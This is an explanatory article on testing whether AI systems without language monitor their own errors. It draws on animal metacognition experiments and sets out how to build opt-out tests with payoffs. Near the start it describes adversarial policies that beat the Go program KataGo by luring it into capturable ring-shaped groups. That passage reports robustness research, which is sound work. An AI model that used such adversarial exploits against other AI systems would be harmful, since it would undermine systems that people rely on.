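# Testing for self-monitoring in AI systems that cannot verbally report

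## What self-monitoring is and what can be tested without words

An AI system is self-monitoring if it tracks its own processing or performance in a way that can guide what it does next. Psychologists call this ability metacognition in people and animals, and they study it in people mostly by asking them how sure they are. Many AI systems, such as those that play board games, sort images or drive motors, cannot answer in language. To find out whether such a system keeps track of its own errors, an evaluator has to use its behaviour and the numbers inside it.

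KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it. The attacker loses to human amateurs, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by luring KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing it. KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at every turn. In a typical loss, this estimate stayed above 99% for most of the game and collapsed very late, often one move before the capture.

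To show that a program like this registers its own unreliability, an evaluator would have to find some output or choice that changes on the positions the program misjudges but not on those it judges well. The evaluator would then have the harder task of showing that the change was more than a learned reaction to ring-shaped groups.

### What these systems have in place of speech

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers in it, called weights. Training changes the weights over many examples until the outputs are close to what the designers want. Developers then usually freeze the weights, so the finished system no longer learns. Between input and output, the network computes layers of intermediate numbers, called activations. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on two boards that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one with the ring broken.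 The activations were fairly similar at layer 25 and strongly different in a few places at layer 26. This shows that the network processes the two boards differently, but not that it represents its evaluation of either board as doubtful.

A network that chooses actions implements a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each action available in the current situation. Designers often train policies to maximize reward, a number such as 1 for a won game and 0 for a lost one. Despite its name, reward is only a quantity in the training calculation, which makes actions that led to more reward more probable.

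KataGo's network outputs probabilities for the next move and, through its value head, an estimate of the chance of winning. A search procedure uses both to look ahead. An evaluator can therefore record a game agent's moves, move probabilities, win estimates and amount of search. An image classifier gives a probability for each category, such as 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for fox and 0.1 for dog. A robot controller gives motor commands and, in some designs, a prediction of the next sensor reading with a margin of error.

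Engineers often read numbers like these as expressions of confidence. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, interprets a classifier's probability as the likelihood that its prediction is correct, but the two can differ considerably. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) tested classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and measured the average gap between the probability a network gives its answer and how often such answers are right. The gap was 0.094 for ConvNeXt, which labelled 86.2% of the images correctly, and 0.038 for a less accurate Vision Transformer, which labelled 81.8% correctly. Earlier studies had found networks to be overconfident, but these newer networks tended to be right more often than their probabilities implied.

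### Monitoring, control and uncertainty about the world

The standard vocabulary for self-monitoring comes from research on memory. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) divides cognition into an object-level, which performs tasks such as recalling a name, and a meta-level, which contains a model of the object-level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object-level to the meta-level, and control is the flow back, which starts, continues or stops an activity.

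Monitoring and control can each occur alone. Nelson and Narens describe a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no influence over it, and neural networks can contain such a mechanism in many ways. KataGo's network has extra outputs, such as a prediction of which player will own each point of the board, that speed up training but that the program ignores when it plays. A program could ignore a confidence output in the same way. IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011, had both monitoring and control. According to the neuroscientist Stephen Fleming in Scientific American's *Can Animals or Computers Have Metacognition?* (2014), Watson computed a confidence rating for each answer and used it to decide whether to buzz in.

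A system can monitor itself poorly, so whether it monitors itself and how well it does so are separate findings. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens recount, students studied each item until they felt sure they would recall it, but then recalled 49% of the items.

Uncertainty about the world is also different from self-monitoring. A forecaster who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads is uncertain about the coin but has reasoned correctly. In machine learning, Valdenegro-Toro distinguishes data uncertainty, which comes from noisy sensors or disputed labels and which more training data cannot remove, from model uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned. A classifier trained on images of a hundred dogs and one cat has a lot of model uncertainty about cats. It can have this uncertainty without monitoring itself. An engineer can estimate model uncertainty from outside,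 for example by training fifteen networks separately and measuring how much their answers differ, and none of the fifteen needs to contain anything that registers the difference. Self-monitoring requires the system itself to carry a signal of its likely error, in a place where the signal can affect what happens next.

Philosophers distinguish self-monitoring from other processing by what a representation is about. Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, call a representation first-order if it is about the world and higher-order if it is about another representation. Seeing a red apple is first-order, while believing that one has a visual representation of a red apple is higher-order. A classifier's output of "cat, 0.6" appears to be about the photograph. But the chance that the photograph shows a cat equals the chance that the answer "cat" is correct,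 so nobody can tell from the output alone whether the network represents anything about its own answer.

Self-monitoring is distinct from having a self-model, which is an internal representation of some part of the system itself, such as its body, position or competence. A robot might have an exact model of its own arm but no signal that separates its good camera estimates from its bad ones, while a classifier might flag its probable errors without representing itself as an object. The two overlap when a system models its own competence.

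The entry on metacognition in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports an objection to broad definitions of the term. If unconscious feedback loops count as metacognitive, then keeping one's balance should too. A robot that corrects its tilt uses information about its body, which is at most a self-model. It would be monitoring itself, in the sense that matters for uncertainty, if some part of it also tracked how reliable its tilt reading was.

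Researchers use the terms loosely. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) uses "self-model" for a component that re-represents an artificial agent's internal workspace, and predicts that removing it will spoil the agent's confidence judgements but not its task performance. In Nelson and Narens's terms, that component does monitoring.

### Four criteria that need no language

Nelson and Narens name people's subjective reports as the main tool for studying monitoring. Researchers who worked with dolphins and monkeys had to replace it, chiefly by letting the animal skip a hard trial. The psychologist Robert Hampton, in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009), reviewed that work and listed four criteria for a laboratory demonstration:

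1. There is a primary behaviour that the experimenter can score for accuracy or efficiency, such as answering exam questions or labelling images.
2. The accuracy or efficiency of that behaviour varies. A subject that is always right gives the experimenter nothing to correlate.
3. There is a secondary, observable behaviour from which to infer monitoring or regulation, such as skipping a question or spending longer on it.
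4. The experimenter measures whether the two are correlated. Were the skipped questions the ones the subject would have got wrong?

Hampton thinks the fourth measurement is most powerful when the experimenter manipulates what the subject knows, for example by including questions about material the subject never saw. AI evaluators who train the network themselves can withhold a whole category of images and be certain that it was absent from the training data.

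KataGo as it stands fails the third criterion. Its moves vary in quality and a stronger analysis can score them, but it has no way to skip a decision for a small fixed reward. Passing and resigning do not count because they are moves in the game with their own consequences. Its win estimate cannot substitute for a skip option either, because the reliability of that estimate is itself in doubt. An evaluator would have to add the option.

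Hampton distinguishes private from public mechanisms of self-monitoring. Both produce sensible behaviour, so meeting all four criteria does not show which one a system uses. Hampton illustrates the difference with two questions put to a psychologist. In the private case, a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book. You search your memory, and you can tell better than anyone else whether the search succeeds. In the public case, a friend asks whether you could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology. You say yes, based on your training and what six-year-olds tend to ask, and your friend could have made that judgement about as well as you. A classifier that declines blurred photographs may be relying on a public cue, because anyone can see the blur.

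Psychologists' stock warning about public cues is Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof but was responding to unconscious signals from his owner. *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) draws a parallel with image classifiers that rival human accuracy but fail on pictures with changes too small for a person to notice, because they rely on superficial textures and patterns. The paper also warns against the opposite mistake of underestimating an ability. Early studies concluded that dogs cannot track a hidden object, but later work found that the dogs were following the container that had held it. A system that fails an opt-out test may likewise have failed for reasons unrelated to monitoring.

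Hampton argues that because animals cannot describe their mental states, a researcher can infer a private mechanism only by excluding the likely public ones. If a neural network's weights are frozen and it uses no random numbers, its inputs determine everything inside it, and anyone with a copy could recompute every activation. For neural networks, a private signal therefore has to mean information about the system's own state that is unavailable to an observer who sees only the stimuli and the behaviour. An evaluator with a copy of the network can also look for the signal directly, which Hampton could not do with animals.

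### Three claims of rising strength

An evaluator who reports that a system monitors itself could mean any of three things:

1. Accuracy tracking: the system's behaviour tracks its own accuracy. It declines, delays or bets low more often on the trials it would get wrong.
2. Private signal: it does so by means of information about its own state that an outside observer of stimulus and behaviour does not have.
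3. Self-representation: the system represents that state as its own.

Hampton's criteria establish only accuracy tracking, and a system can meet them by using a public cue alone. Showing that a system uses a private signal requires evidence that its declines still follow its errors when the public cues are equal, for example among images of the same category and sharpness.

Getting from a private signal to self-representation is harder, and people who accept the same data disagree about whether the step is necessary. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes two camps. Monists, including the philosopher Peter Carruthers, hold that uncertainty is metacognitive only when the subject explicitly judges that it is uncertain. Dualists also accept a procedural kind of metacognition, in which feelings such as the sense of knowing carry the uncertainty without such a judgement. Evidence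 for a private signal may therefore already amount to metacognition for dualists, while for monists an internal quantity that rises when an answer is shaky and leads the system to decline to answer could still be only a weak belief about the stimulus. One dualist argument separates metacognition from mere regulation partly by saying that metacognitive feelings are conscious. This is of little use for machines, because an evaluator has no independent way to check whether a Go program has conscious feelings.

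### Why evaluators ask

One reason is reliability. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of physicians, who expect a prediction to come with some indication of how far to trust it, and argues that a model should signal "I don't know" when it cannot answer correctly. Such a signal is still needed after known faults are repaired. After KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training, Wang and colleagues trained their attacker further and won 47% of games against an updated version that searched 4,096 steps per move. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports another ring-building attacker, which beat an even later version in 56% of games at 65,536 steps per move. A program with a usable signal of its own unreliability could search longer on such positions or hand them to a person. Accuracy tracking might be enough for this purpose if it holds up on unfamiliar inputs, but it may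 well not hold up if it relies on a public cue that the agent picked up in training.

The other reason is the debate about machine consciousness. Butlin and colleagues drew up fourteen "indicator properties" from scientific theories of consciousness. One of them, HOT-2, is metacognitive monitoring that distinguishes reliable perceptual representations from noise. Two separate items are closer to self-models: a predictive model of the system's own attention, and a model of how its outputs affect its inputs. The list has become a common starting point, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) builds directly on it. Butlin and colleagues prefer to examine how a system works, because training can produce human-like behaviour by different means. Butlin (2026), in *Consciousness and AI*, calls this the gaming problem and considers it most acute for language models, which learn from human text.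 A game agent without language has no such text to imitate, but reward can still teach it to press a decline button.

None of the three claims is about experience. Accuracy tracking and private signals concern how behaviour comes about, and self-representation concerns what a system represents. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025) uses indicators only to inform how probable it is that a given system is conscious, and HOT-2 matters mainly to those who give weight to higher-order theories, on which a mental state is conscious when the subject in some way represents being in it. HOT-2 would also be easy to build. Butlin and colleagues sketch a second network that reads the first network's activations and outputs one number, the probability that the first network's representation is accurate. Defenders of the theory behind HOT-2 also require the monitor's output to feed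 a general system for forming beliefs and making decisions, which an image classifier does not have.

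## The animal experiments the tests come from

Psychologists published the first test of metacognition in an animal in 1995. In that test and most later ones, the animal has a primary task and a secondary response, such as declining the trial, betting on its answer or looking for more information. The secondary response can be offered before the test, alongside it or after the animal answers. This timing affects which explanations other than a private signal remain possible.

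### A third paddle for a dolphin

In the 1995 experiment, J. D. Smith and colleagues played tones to a bottlenosed dolphin. The dolphin was supposed to press the left paddle for a tone of 2,100 Hz and the right paddle for any lower tone, down to 1,200 Hz. It often chose the left paddle for tones just below 2,100 Hz. Once the dolphin had learned the task, Smith and colleagues added a third paddle, which replaced the current trial with an easy one, a 1,200 Hz tone. The dolphin seldom used this paddle after low tones and used it more often the closer the tone was to 2,100 Hz. People who did a similar task with an escape option behaved almost the same way.

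The dolphin's behaviour meets all four of Hampton's criteria, but Hampton describes three ways it could have arisen without a private signal. The simplest involves an environmental cue, the pitch of the tone. Tones near 2,100 Hz had earned the dolphin fewer rewards, so it could have learned to use the third paddle whenever it heard one. Hampton suggests testing this by moving the task to a new range, where the dolphin has to tell a 3,100 Hz tone from tones of 2,200 to 3,099 Hz. A dolphin that had learned to use the third paddle when unsure would use it just below 3,100 Hz from the start, while one that had learned to use it for particular tones would have to learn the new ones.

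The dolphin could also have relied on a behavioural cue, meaning something it did itself. Animals often waver when they do not know which response to make, and Smith and colleagues saw the dolphin waver on tones near 2,100 Hz. If wavering had usually ended in failure, the dolphin could have learned to decline whenever it wavered, using a cue that an onlooker could also have used.

Hampton's remaining alternative explanation, response competition, requires no cue. All three paddles were available at once, and the dolphin could use only one. A hard tone produces only a weak tendency towards the left or right paddle, so the dolphin is more likely to use the third.

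A 1997 experiment, in which rhesus monkeys judged the density of dots on a screen, is open to the same objections. In 1998 Smith and colleagues removed the environmental cue. They showed two monkeys four random shapes in a row, then a single shape, and the monkeys had to indicate whether it had been in the list or decline the test. Monkeys, like people, remember the first and last items of a list best, and among listed shapes, these monkeys declined most often on those from the middle. The experimenters assigned 101 shapes to positions at random, so nothing visible at the test revealed a shape's position. However, the decline option still appeared together with the test, so wavering and response competition remained possible explanations. One monkey, Baker, also declined most often when the shape had not been in the list, although it was quite accurate on those trials. Hampton suggests checking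 whether Baker was slow to reject such shapes. If so, Baker may have declined when it was slow, even where slowness did not mean error.

### Declining before the test

In an experiment published in 2001, Hampton removed response competition by having monkeys choose whether to take a memory test before the test images appeared. A monkey saw a sample image and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several images. Hampton lengthened the delay until the monkeys scored between chance and perfection. At the end of the delay, the monkey could accept the test and earn a favourite food for a correct answer, or decline it and receive a less attractive food for certain. On other trials, the monkey had to take the test.

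The monkeys were more accurate on tests they accepted than on tests they had to take. If they had declined at random, the two scores would have been about the same. Hampton then manipulated their memory directly. On some trials he showed them no sample, and they overwhelmingly declined the test that followed. They also declined more often after long delays than after short ones.

Hampton considers environmental cues ruled out because the images were new every day and the monkeys' use of the decline option carried over to trials without a sample. The second reason holds only if the monkeys had not already learned to decline on such trials, since an onlooker could also have noticed that no sample had appeared. Behavioural cues are unlikely because the monkeys could not hesitate over a test they had not seen. A monkey might instead have noticed whether it was alert or inattentive, perhaps from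 its posture, and declined when inattentive. This would explain the trials without a sample only if seeing a sample triggers the alert state. Hampton tentatively concludes that the monkeys were monitoring their memory. They may have done so through something as simple as a flag that marks whether a memory is present and carries no information about its content.

In *Metacognition in the Rat*, Foote and Crystal (2007) also offered the choice before the test. According to Scientific American's *Rat-Think*, their rats had learned to classify noises as short (2 to 3.6 seconds) or long (4.4 to 8 seconds). A correct answer earned a large food reward, declining earned a small one, and a wrong answer earned nothing. The rats declined more often when the duration was close to the boundary, such as 4.4 seconds. National Geographic's *Rats check their own knowledge before taking a test* reports that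 they were also much more accurate on tests they accepted than on tests they had to take.

The rats chose before answering, but they had already heard the noise, so its duration could have served as a cue, just as pitch could have for the dolphin. Hampton notes that Foote and Crystal did not test the rats on new durations. Crystal and Foote (2009) themselves became more sceptical, concluding from formal models in *Metacognition in Animals* that simpler mechanisms could explain the data from existing methods. Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009) replied in *Animal Metacognition* that associative learning explains some of the field's important results poorly. In *Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight*, Hampton (2019) described the evidence for rats as comparatively strong.

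### Betting after the answer

Kornell, Son and Terrace had monkeys give an answer and then bet on whether it was right. The Association for Psychological Science's *Monkeys’ Ability to Reflect on their Thoughts May Have Implications for Infants* describes the memory version of their task. Two monkeys saw six new photographs one at a time. One of the six then appeared on a touchscreen with eight others the monkey had not seen, and the monkey had to touch the one it had seen. Before learning whether it was right, the monkey chose between two betting icons. If it chose the high-risk icon, it gained three tokens for a correct answer and lost three for an error, while the low-risk icon always earned it one. The monkey got food once it had collected enough tokens.

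If the monkey is right with probability *p*, a high-risk bet earns an average of 3*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 3 tokens. This is more than the one token from a safe bet only when *p* is above two thirds. A monkey that always made the same bet would therefore earn fewer tokens than one that bet high on easy trials and low on hard ones. Both monkeys tended to bet high after correct answers and low after errors.

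Because the monkeys bet after answering, the bet could not compete with the answer. They also carried their betting over from perceptual tests to a memory test, which is evidence against the idea that they had learned a habit tied to particular images. But by the time they bet, they had already experienced how hard the trial was. Hampton points out that slow answers went with both errors and small bets, so the monkeys may have bet low because they had been slow. Transfer between tasks does not rule this out, since slow answers are likely to signal errors in both.

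Researchers can also offer the same bets before the animal answers. Ferrigno et al. (2019) describe a version in which the betting screen appears immediately after the sample. Ferrigno, Kornell and Cantlon (2017) found that monkeys were more confident about high-contrast images, although contrast made no difference to their accuracy. Some psychologists count this as evidence for metacognition, because people are prone to similar illusions of confidence. The result also shows that a visible feature of the stimulus can influence confidence even in the monkey species with the strongest record on these tests.

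Animals can also bet without tokens. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) describes an experiment in which chimpanzees answered a memory question on a computer that gave no feedback. If they were right, food appeared at another location, but they lost it unless they were already there when it appeared. They went there more often after correct answers than after errors.

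### Looking for missing food

Call and Carpenter's tube task, published in 2001, needs much less training. The experimenter hides food in one of several opaque tubes, either in view of the subject or behind a barrier. The subject may bend down and look through the tubes before choosing one. Children, chimpanzees and orangutans looked more often when they had not seen where the food went. Hampton and colleagues later found the same in rhesus monkeys.

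The animal can look during the same period in which it can choose, so response competition remains a possible explanation. An animal that knows where the food is has a strong tendency to reach for that tube, while one that does not know has time to look around. A simpler rule, "search until you see food", would also produce much of the result. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques*, add that animals could learn to treat the barrier itself as a signal to look.

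Several results count against these accounts. On 17 to 34% of trials, depending on the species, apes chose the correct tube after looking only into an empty one, although an ape following the rule would have kept searching. *Spontaneous Metacognition in Rhesus Monkeys* reports an experiment in which 120 monkeys had one trial each. Monkeys whose view of the hiding had been blocked tended to peer into a central spot from which they could check both hiding places. With only one trial, they could not have learned during the experiment when looking helped.

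Call also varied the value of the food and found that the apes looked more when the food was better. If looking and reaching competed, better food should have strengthened the urge to reach for a tube whose contents the ape already knew, and so reduced unnecessary looks. Call compared the extra looking to a traveller who checks for a passport several times because checking takes little effort and forgetting it would have serious consequences. Subias and colleagues caution that apes may simply enjoy looking at good food.

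Subias and colleagues tested ten free-ranging Japanese macaques with four tubes, one of which held food. The experimenter put a finger either into the baited tube only, which revealed the food's location, or into all four, which concealed it. They varied the height of the apparatus to make looking easier or harder, and the reward was either a peanut or a less popular vegetable. The macaques looked more when they did not know where the food was. When looking took more effort, they mainly cut unnecessary looks. Better food did not have the effect that response competition predicts.

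### What each design leaves open

Hampton's 2009 review rates how well each alternative could explain the main results. In the table below, "possible" means the alternative is enough to explain the result, and "no" means the design rules it out.

| Experiment | Secondary response comes | Environmental cues | Behavioural cues | Response competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin, tones (1995) | with the test | possible | possible | possible |
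| Rhesus monkeys, dot density (1997) | with the test | possible | possible | possible |
| Rhesus monkeys, lists of shapes (1998) | with the test | no | possible | possible |
| Apes, children and rhesus monkeys, tubes (2001, 2004) | with the choice of tube | unlikely | unlikely | possible |
| Rhesus monkeys, token bets (2007) | after the answer | no | possible | no |
| Rats, noise durations (2007) | before the test | possible | unlikely | no |
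| Rhesus monkeys, memory (2001) | before the test | no | unlikely | no |

Hampton rates introspection, meaning access to a private signal, as a possible explanation for every experiment. Hampton's own memory experiment does the most to rule out the other explanations, because it combines an early choice with constantly changing images and directly manipulates what the monkeys could know.

The result can depend on when the animal has to choose whether to take the test. In two experiments that Subias and colleagues describe, orangutans and gorillas could try to remember which cup hid two grapes or settle for a cup that always held one. They tended to take the safe cup when they lacked information. When the experimenters offered it before the memory test, however, only one animal in each experiment still used it to avoid such trials. The others may have succeeded earlier through response competition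 or learned associations. But an animal that chooses early also has less information to go on. Hampton reports that monkeys improve their accuracy more when they decide with the test in view than when they decide beforehand, perhaps because seeing the test images makes a memory feel stronger or weaker. An animal that fails when it has to choose early could therefore still be able to monitor its memory, but only when the test is present.

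### Which animals pass

By 2024, Subias and colleagues saw a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their cognitive processes, and that simple associative learning cannot fully explain their behaviour. They rate the evidence as high for chimpanzees, orangutans, gorillas and rhesus macaques, which have succeeded on several kinds of test with suitable controls. They rate it as moderate for bonobos, Guinea baboons, tufted capuchins and two other macaque species, and as low for lemurs. These ratings partly reflect how researchers have tested each species. Most ape studies used tubes and little training, while rhesus macaques often had extensive training on computers. Only one study has tested lemurs, using the tube task.

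Three studies of pigeons between 1999 and 2008 found no reliable metacognitive behaviour. Later experiments found that some pigeons, bantams and large-billed crows could judge an answer they had already given, but could not predict whether they would succeed.

Loconsole, Schnell and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty monitoring in Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius)*, report a more positive result for birds. They hid a jay's favourite food under one of two red cups and shuffled the cups once on easy trials and three to four times on hard ones. The jay could lift one red cup, or a blue cup that held its second-favourite food. Three of the seven jays chose the blue cup on 71 to 75% of hard trials. When these three chose a red cup on a hard trial, they were right 80 to 83% of the time. Loconsole and colleagues infer that the three jays chose a red cup when they felt confident, rather than simply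 reacting to the number of shuffles.

This inference is weak. The blue cup was always available, so there were no forced trials to show how the three jays would have done on the trials they skipped. They may just have been better at following the cups. Their accuracy figures also come from only about a dozen attempts each. Another jay, Godot, took the blue cup on only 13.6% of the hard trials, even though it did no better than guessing on the ones it attempted (39.5% correct).

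Results for capuchin monkeys are the most contradictory. In one memory experiment, two capuchins declined the test more often after longer delays, but only one was more accurate on tests it chose than on tests it had to take. Capuchins have also looked into transparent tubes, where looking was pointless, and in other experiments they rarely used an "uncertain" response even when errors brought a penalty. Reports of the same study can differ. Of five capuchins in a 2009 tube experiment, Subias and colleagues count three that looked less when they had seen the food hidden. Jordan, Allritz and colleagues count one in *Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys* (2025), and say that most became selective only after training.

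Jordan and colleagues gave nine capuchins a task closer to their natural behaviour. Each of three cups had an upper and a lower compartment, and only one cup held food in both. The monkeys had five seconds to stand up and look into the top or crouch and look into the bottom before the experimenter invited them to choose. They peeked more often when the cups were opaque than when they were transparent. The delay before the choice makes response competition less likely than in the usual tube task. But all the sessions with transparent cups came first, and opaque cups look different, so this comparison alone can't rule out that the monkeys were reacting to the cups' appearance or to the change.

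Psychologists disagree about what such failures mean. If simple reward learning were enough to pass, capuchins should pass more easily than they do, so some researchers treat the differences between species as evidence that the species that succeed have real metacognition. But capuchins tolerate risk well, and they declined more often when experimenters changed the rewards. An animal that rarely declines may have no signal of its own uncertainty, or it may have one and prefer to gamble. Watson (2024), in *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?*, models bias and metacognition as separate traits, which a simple count of declines cannot distinguish.

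## Building an opt-out test for an artificial agent

An evaluator can give an artificial agent much the same test that the dolphin and the monkeys took. The work goes in this order:

1. Choose a primary task whose difficulty varies in steps.
2. Train the agent until its accuracy is stable and lies between chance and perfection.
3. Add an action that declines the trial.
4. Set the payoffs for a correct answer, an error and a decline.
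5. Fix when in the trial, and on which trials, the agent can decline.
6. Freeze the weights.
7. Test the agent on new trials.

Song, Yang and Wang (2017) covered most of these steps in *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks*. They trained a recurrent network, whose activations carry over from one moment to the next, by reward alone on a task copied from experiments with monkeys.

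### A task the agent sometimes gets wrong

In that task, the subject watches a cloud of dots. Some of the dots drift together to the left or the right while the others jump at random, and the subject must report the direction of the drift. The share of dots that drift together, called the coherence, sets the difficulty. At 51.2% the direction is obvious, and at 3.2% the subject does little better than chance. At 0% there is no right answer, so the experimenter rewards half the answers at random.

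Song and colleagues gave their network the motion as two noisy streams of numbers, one for each direction. Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026), in *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, instead trained agents on images of 55 by 55 pixels showing seven dots, at seven levels of motion coherence from 0 to 100%. Their agents answered faster and more accurately at high coherence, as monkeys do. The agents had no option to decline, but an evaluator could add one.

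Random-dot trials also vary in difficulty within a coherence level. Of two trials at 6.4% coherence, one may be harder because its random dots cancel out the drift. An agent that reacts only to the coherence level will decline both trials equally often, while one that registers how weak its own evidence was should decline the harder trial more often. Training trials need this variation too. When Wispinski and colleagues trained agents only on noiseless motion, the agents did not learn to combine evidence over time, and their average accuracy on noisy motion did not exceed 80.3%, the most that a single moment of motion allows.

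The agent must perform above chance but still make errors, because otherwise it won't have both good and bad trials to tell apart. Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2018), in *Psychlab*, kept agents in this range with a staircase, a procedure that adjusts difficulty to performance. Each new trial is equally likely to come from the current level, the next harder level, or a random level up to the current one. The staircase moves up a level if the agent gets at least 75% of the trials from the harder level right, and moves down if it gets fewer than 50% of the trials from the current level right. In a two-choice task, the lower threshold should be above 50%, because an agent that guesses will score about 50%. For the test itself, the evaluator should return to a fixed mix of levels, so that the agent's behaviour does not change the difficulty.

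A result from a single network might be an accident of its random starting weights, so it is also worth training several agents that differ only in those weights and treating each as one subject. Wispinski and colleagues trained ten of each kind for their main comparisons.

### When declining pays

Suppose a correct answer earns *R*, an error costs *C* and declining earns *D*. If the agent's chance of being right on a trial is *p*, answering earns on average *pR* − (1 − *p*)*C*. An agent that maximises reward should decline when this is less than *D*:

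*pR* − (1 − *p*)*C* < *D*

Collecting the terms in *p* gives

*p* < (*D* + *C*) / (*R* + *C*).

The right-hand side is the threshold. With *R* = 1, *C* = 1 and *D* = 0.2, it is 1.2 / 2 = 0.6, so the agent should decline whenever its chance of being right is below 60%.

In a two-choice task, declining can earn more than answering only if 2*D* + *C* is greater than *R*. An agent that picks the likelier answer is right at least half the time, so the threshold must be above 0.5. If a decline earns nothing (*D* = 0) and *R* and *C* are both 1, the threshold is exactly 0.5. The test is then void, because an agent that never declined would be behaving perfectly whether or not it had any signal of its own errors. Raising *C* to 3 fixes this by moving the threshold to 0.75. With four choices, guessing is right only a quarter of the time, so a threshold of 0.5 is usable.

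| Payoffs | Threshold | In a two-choice task |
|---|---|---|
| *R* = 1, *C* = 1, *D* = 0.2 | 0.60 | usable |
| *R* = 1, *C* = 1, *D* = 0 | 0.50 | void |
| *R* = 1, *C* = 3, *D* = 0 | 0.75 | usable |
| *R* = 1, *C* = 0, *D* = 0.7 (Song and colleagues) | 0.70 | usable |
| *R* = 3, *C* = 3, *D* = 1 (the monkeys' token bets) | 0.67 | usable |

Song and colleagues made the decline option worth 0.7 of a correct answer and did not penalise errors. Leaving out the penalty has a practical advantage, because Leibo and colleagues found in their early experiments that agents learned more slowly and less stably when wrong answers earned negative rewards.

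All three payoffs have to be in the same units, which is hard to arrange with animals. *The influence of evidence volatility on choice, reaction time and confidence* describes a monkey that received about 55% of the usual juice for declining and a five-second timeout after an error. Without the timeout, its threshold would be about 0.55. The timeout raises it by an amount that depends on how much juice five seconds are worth to the monkey. With an artificial agent, the evaluator sets every number, but time can still affect the payoffs. Many training methods discount later rewards, and some environments subtract reward at every step. If declining ends the trial sooner, it is worth more than *D*. Making every trial the same length removes this problem.

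Letting a trial run out can also carry a hidden payoff. If an error scores −1 and silence scores 0, the agent can use silence to decline any trial, even a forced one. The evaluator should penalise silence at least as heavily as an error. Song and colleagues required their networks to make a choice on at least 99% of trials.

### When the agent can decline

For a network that chooses among actions, the decline option is one more output. The agent also needs an input that shows when the option is available, to distinguish free trials from forced ones.

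Song and colleagues offered the opt-out option on a random half of the trials, and only after the dots had disappeared, partway through a delay of 1.2 to 1.8 seconds. Free and forced trials were identical until then, so the network had to process the dots on both. If the option had been visible from the start, the network could have learned to process the dots less thoroughly on free trials, and the two kinds of trial would not have been comparable.

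The trained network chose the sure option more often when coherence was low or the dots appeared only briefly. When it turned the sure option down, it was more accurate than on forced trials of the same coherence and duration. Monkeys show the same pattern, according to *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*. Song and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that the network was responding to more than the difficulty of the stimulus. A second network, in *A recurrent neural network framework for flexible and adaptive decision making*, also chose the sure option more often when the motion was weak or brief.

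In Song and colleagues' task, the network chooses between left, right and the sure option in a single step at the end of the delay, as the dolphin chose between three paddles. It does not answer first and bet afterwards, although they call the task post-decision wagering. Hampton's worry about response competition therefore applies. The network computes a score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, so the actions compete directly. If weak evidence lowers the scores for left and right, the probability of declining goes up even when the score for declining stays the same.

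An evaluator can prevent the options to decline and to answer from competing by splitting the choice into two steps, as in Hampton's memory test. At the first step the agent can only accept or decline, and at a later step it can only go left or right. This makes the task harder, so an agent with a usable signal might fail for other reasons.

### Freezing and testing

If the weights can still change during the test, the agent may learn from the test itself which stimuli to decline. Wispinski and colleagues froze their networks' parameters before analysing performance. Freezing the parameters is not quite enough for a recurrent network, because its activations can carry information from one trial to the next. The evaluator should also reset the activations between trials and give the agent no feedback on its answers.

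When an animal declines a trial, the evaluator cannot find out what it would have answered. With an artificial agent, the evaluator can save the agent's complete state just before the option appears, then let one copy choose whether to answer and make another copy answer. This shows whether the agent would have been right on each trial it declined. If the network uses random numbers, as Song's did, the evaluator can run the forced copy a thousand times from the same saved state. The share of correct answers estimates *p* for that trial, and the evaluator can compare this estimate with the threshold.

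Payoffs are harder to vary with an artificial agent than with an animal. A monkey can notice that the safe food has become better and adjust, but an agent with frozen weights cannot adjust to a new value of *D* unless it receives that value as an input and met a range of values in training. An evaluator who wants to measure declines at several thresholds has to plan for this before training or train a separate agent for each value.

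### Systems that have no way to decline

Most deployed systems were not built with a decline option, and the right addition depends on what the system does.

In Go, passing and resigning do not count as declining, and giving resignation a fixed value does not help. If a win earned 1, a loss 0 and a resignation 0.3, a program maximising reward would resign whenever its chance of winning fell below 30%, even if it understood the position perfectly. The evaluator instead needs a set of separate positions, each with a known best move, in which the program either plays a move or skips the position for a fixed reward. Whether to skip then depends on how likely the program's own move is to be right, not on the state of the game. For KataGo, the hard positions could include the large rings that it misjudges.

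For an image classifier, the equivalent is a reject class, an extra output alongside "cat" and "dog". If the training examples for "reject" are blurred or strange photographs chosen by a person, the network learns one more category of picture. If the examples are pictures the network itself got wrong, or if it learns from the payoffs above, the reject output has to follow the network's errors. The evaluator can also skip this training and reject whenever the highest probability is below the threshold. Because the evaluator wrote that rule, the test then measures how good the probability is, but not whether the network uses it.

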